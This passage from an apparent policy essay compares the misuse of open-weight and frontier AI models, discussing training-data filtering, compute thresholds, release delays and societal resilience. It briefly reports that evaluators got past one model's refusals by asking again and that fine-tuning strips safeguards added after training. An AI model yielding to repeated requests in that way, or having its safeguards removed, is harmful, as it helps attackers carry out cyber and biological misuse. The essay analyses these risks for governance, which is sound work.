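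Open models were well behind the best closed models in July, but their safeguards did little to limit what an attacker could do with them. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks it was given. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Moonshot has since tried a different approach, announcing in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If the ability is really missing, this could be more durable than a refusal. But the ability may be suppressed and easy to restore, and only a study like OpenAI's would settle which is true.

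The evidence is thinner for biology. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, when it did so for ChatGPT Agent as a precaution. If open models trail in biology by four to ten months, as they have on general and cyber tests, some open model would have reached that level between late 2025 and May 2026. No published measurement seems to confirm or refute this, since CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to answer but not its capability in biology.

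### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove any safeguard a developer adds to an open model, the developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They then fine-tuned the models on such text, as an attacker might.

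The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

However, the method has a serious limit, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents could get help understanding them. The models were also small. A much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it had learned, and nobody has tested this at the scale of Kimi K3.

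OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look less encouraging. The company cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. But halving the data is very different from removing it, because a model trained on half of a large body of material still learns the subject.

Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for computer attacks. The knowledge needed to make a particular pathogen more dangerous is specialised, and a developer can leave it out without making the model worse at writing software or summarising contracts. Hacking skill comes largely from programming ability and persistence over long tasks, both of which customers want. Most of the hacking failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from a lack of general competence, so a better general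 model would have avoided them without special training.

And filtering helps only if the other developers do it too. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 kept using version 1.

### Where should the rules aim?

The main proposals change different parts of the two-period comparison. Safeguards on frontier models reduce the share of misuse attempts that get through in the first period. Controls on release lengthen that period, and defences outside the models reduce the number of attacks in the second.

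*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for acting on the most capable models before anyone deploys them, because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and a regulator that can enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

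Stable Diffusion supports their point about timing, since Stability AI filtered the training data only after it had released version 1 and could no longer recall it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which suggests that strong safeguards on a frontier service can work, though only Anthropic can check that finding.

Most of the documented image abuse came from models that frontier rules would not have covered. That counts against such rules as a remedy for misuse in general, but Anderljung and colleagues proposed them to address severe risks to public safety. A harder problem is that a rule for whoever leads the field would not apply to a developer who releases the same capability six months later, because that developer would not be at the frontier by then.

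A fixed compute threshold avoids this problem, since a follower crosses it too. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a first filter because compute broadly tracks capability and regulators can use it early to identify which models deserve a closer look. They don't think the threshold alone should determine what a developer must do next.

The intrusions fit this view, since they mostly involved Claude models that almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and training methods improve 2.5-fold a year, as they did in image recognition, another developer could reach it with fewer than 10^25 after two and a half years. Kimi K2.5, which was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, roughly matched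 GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release.

Hooker makes this objection at length in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, post-training and more compute at the time of use can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Stable Diffusion and GPT-J, which used hundreds of times less training compute than the EU's threshold, are good evidence for her argument. So is GLM-5.3, whose developer credited all its gains to post-training.

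Those examples are weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse. Small models did harm in tasks within their abilities, and none has broken into anything like Zero Energy. Compute may therefore be a fair guide to which models could first enable a mass-casualty attack, even if it is a poor guide to which models people misuse. Biology programs trained with little compute are a worrying exception.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner (2025) assumes that capabilities will spread whatever regulators do. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and wants society to use it to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models as a short window for defenders.

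According to Anthropic, the gap in 2026 between Mythos Preview and open models of similar ability was about five months. That is enough time to find and patch many software flaws, but far too little to develop and stockpile a vaccine or to persuade every supplier of genetic material to screen its orders.

The older cases give little reason to expect that anyone will use the time well. Nobody built defences against sexual deepfakes in the four months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and the EU's ban on AI systems that make them took effect more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. The buffer strategy also depends on good safeguards at the frontier, since without them a few companies' customers can do the damage before open models catch up.

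Societal resilience doesn't depend on knowing which model will be misused or when. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will.

Much of the record supports them. Most of the intrusions exploited stolen passwords and unpatched systems, which any organisation could have fixed whatever model the attacker used. A supplier that refuses a suspicious order stops the attacker whether they used an open model or a frontier service.

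The case for resilience as a substitute for the other measures is weaker. With the invented numbers, outside defences would have to stop nearly 99 in 100 attacks to make open access as safe as a guarded service, and few defences in any field do that well. Defences that stopped 90% would still leave 0.6 expected attacks over the three open years, eight times as many as in the nine guarded months. Halving the period of open access would halve that figure to 0.3, so delaying a release is worthwhile even where the defences are good.
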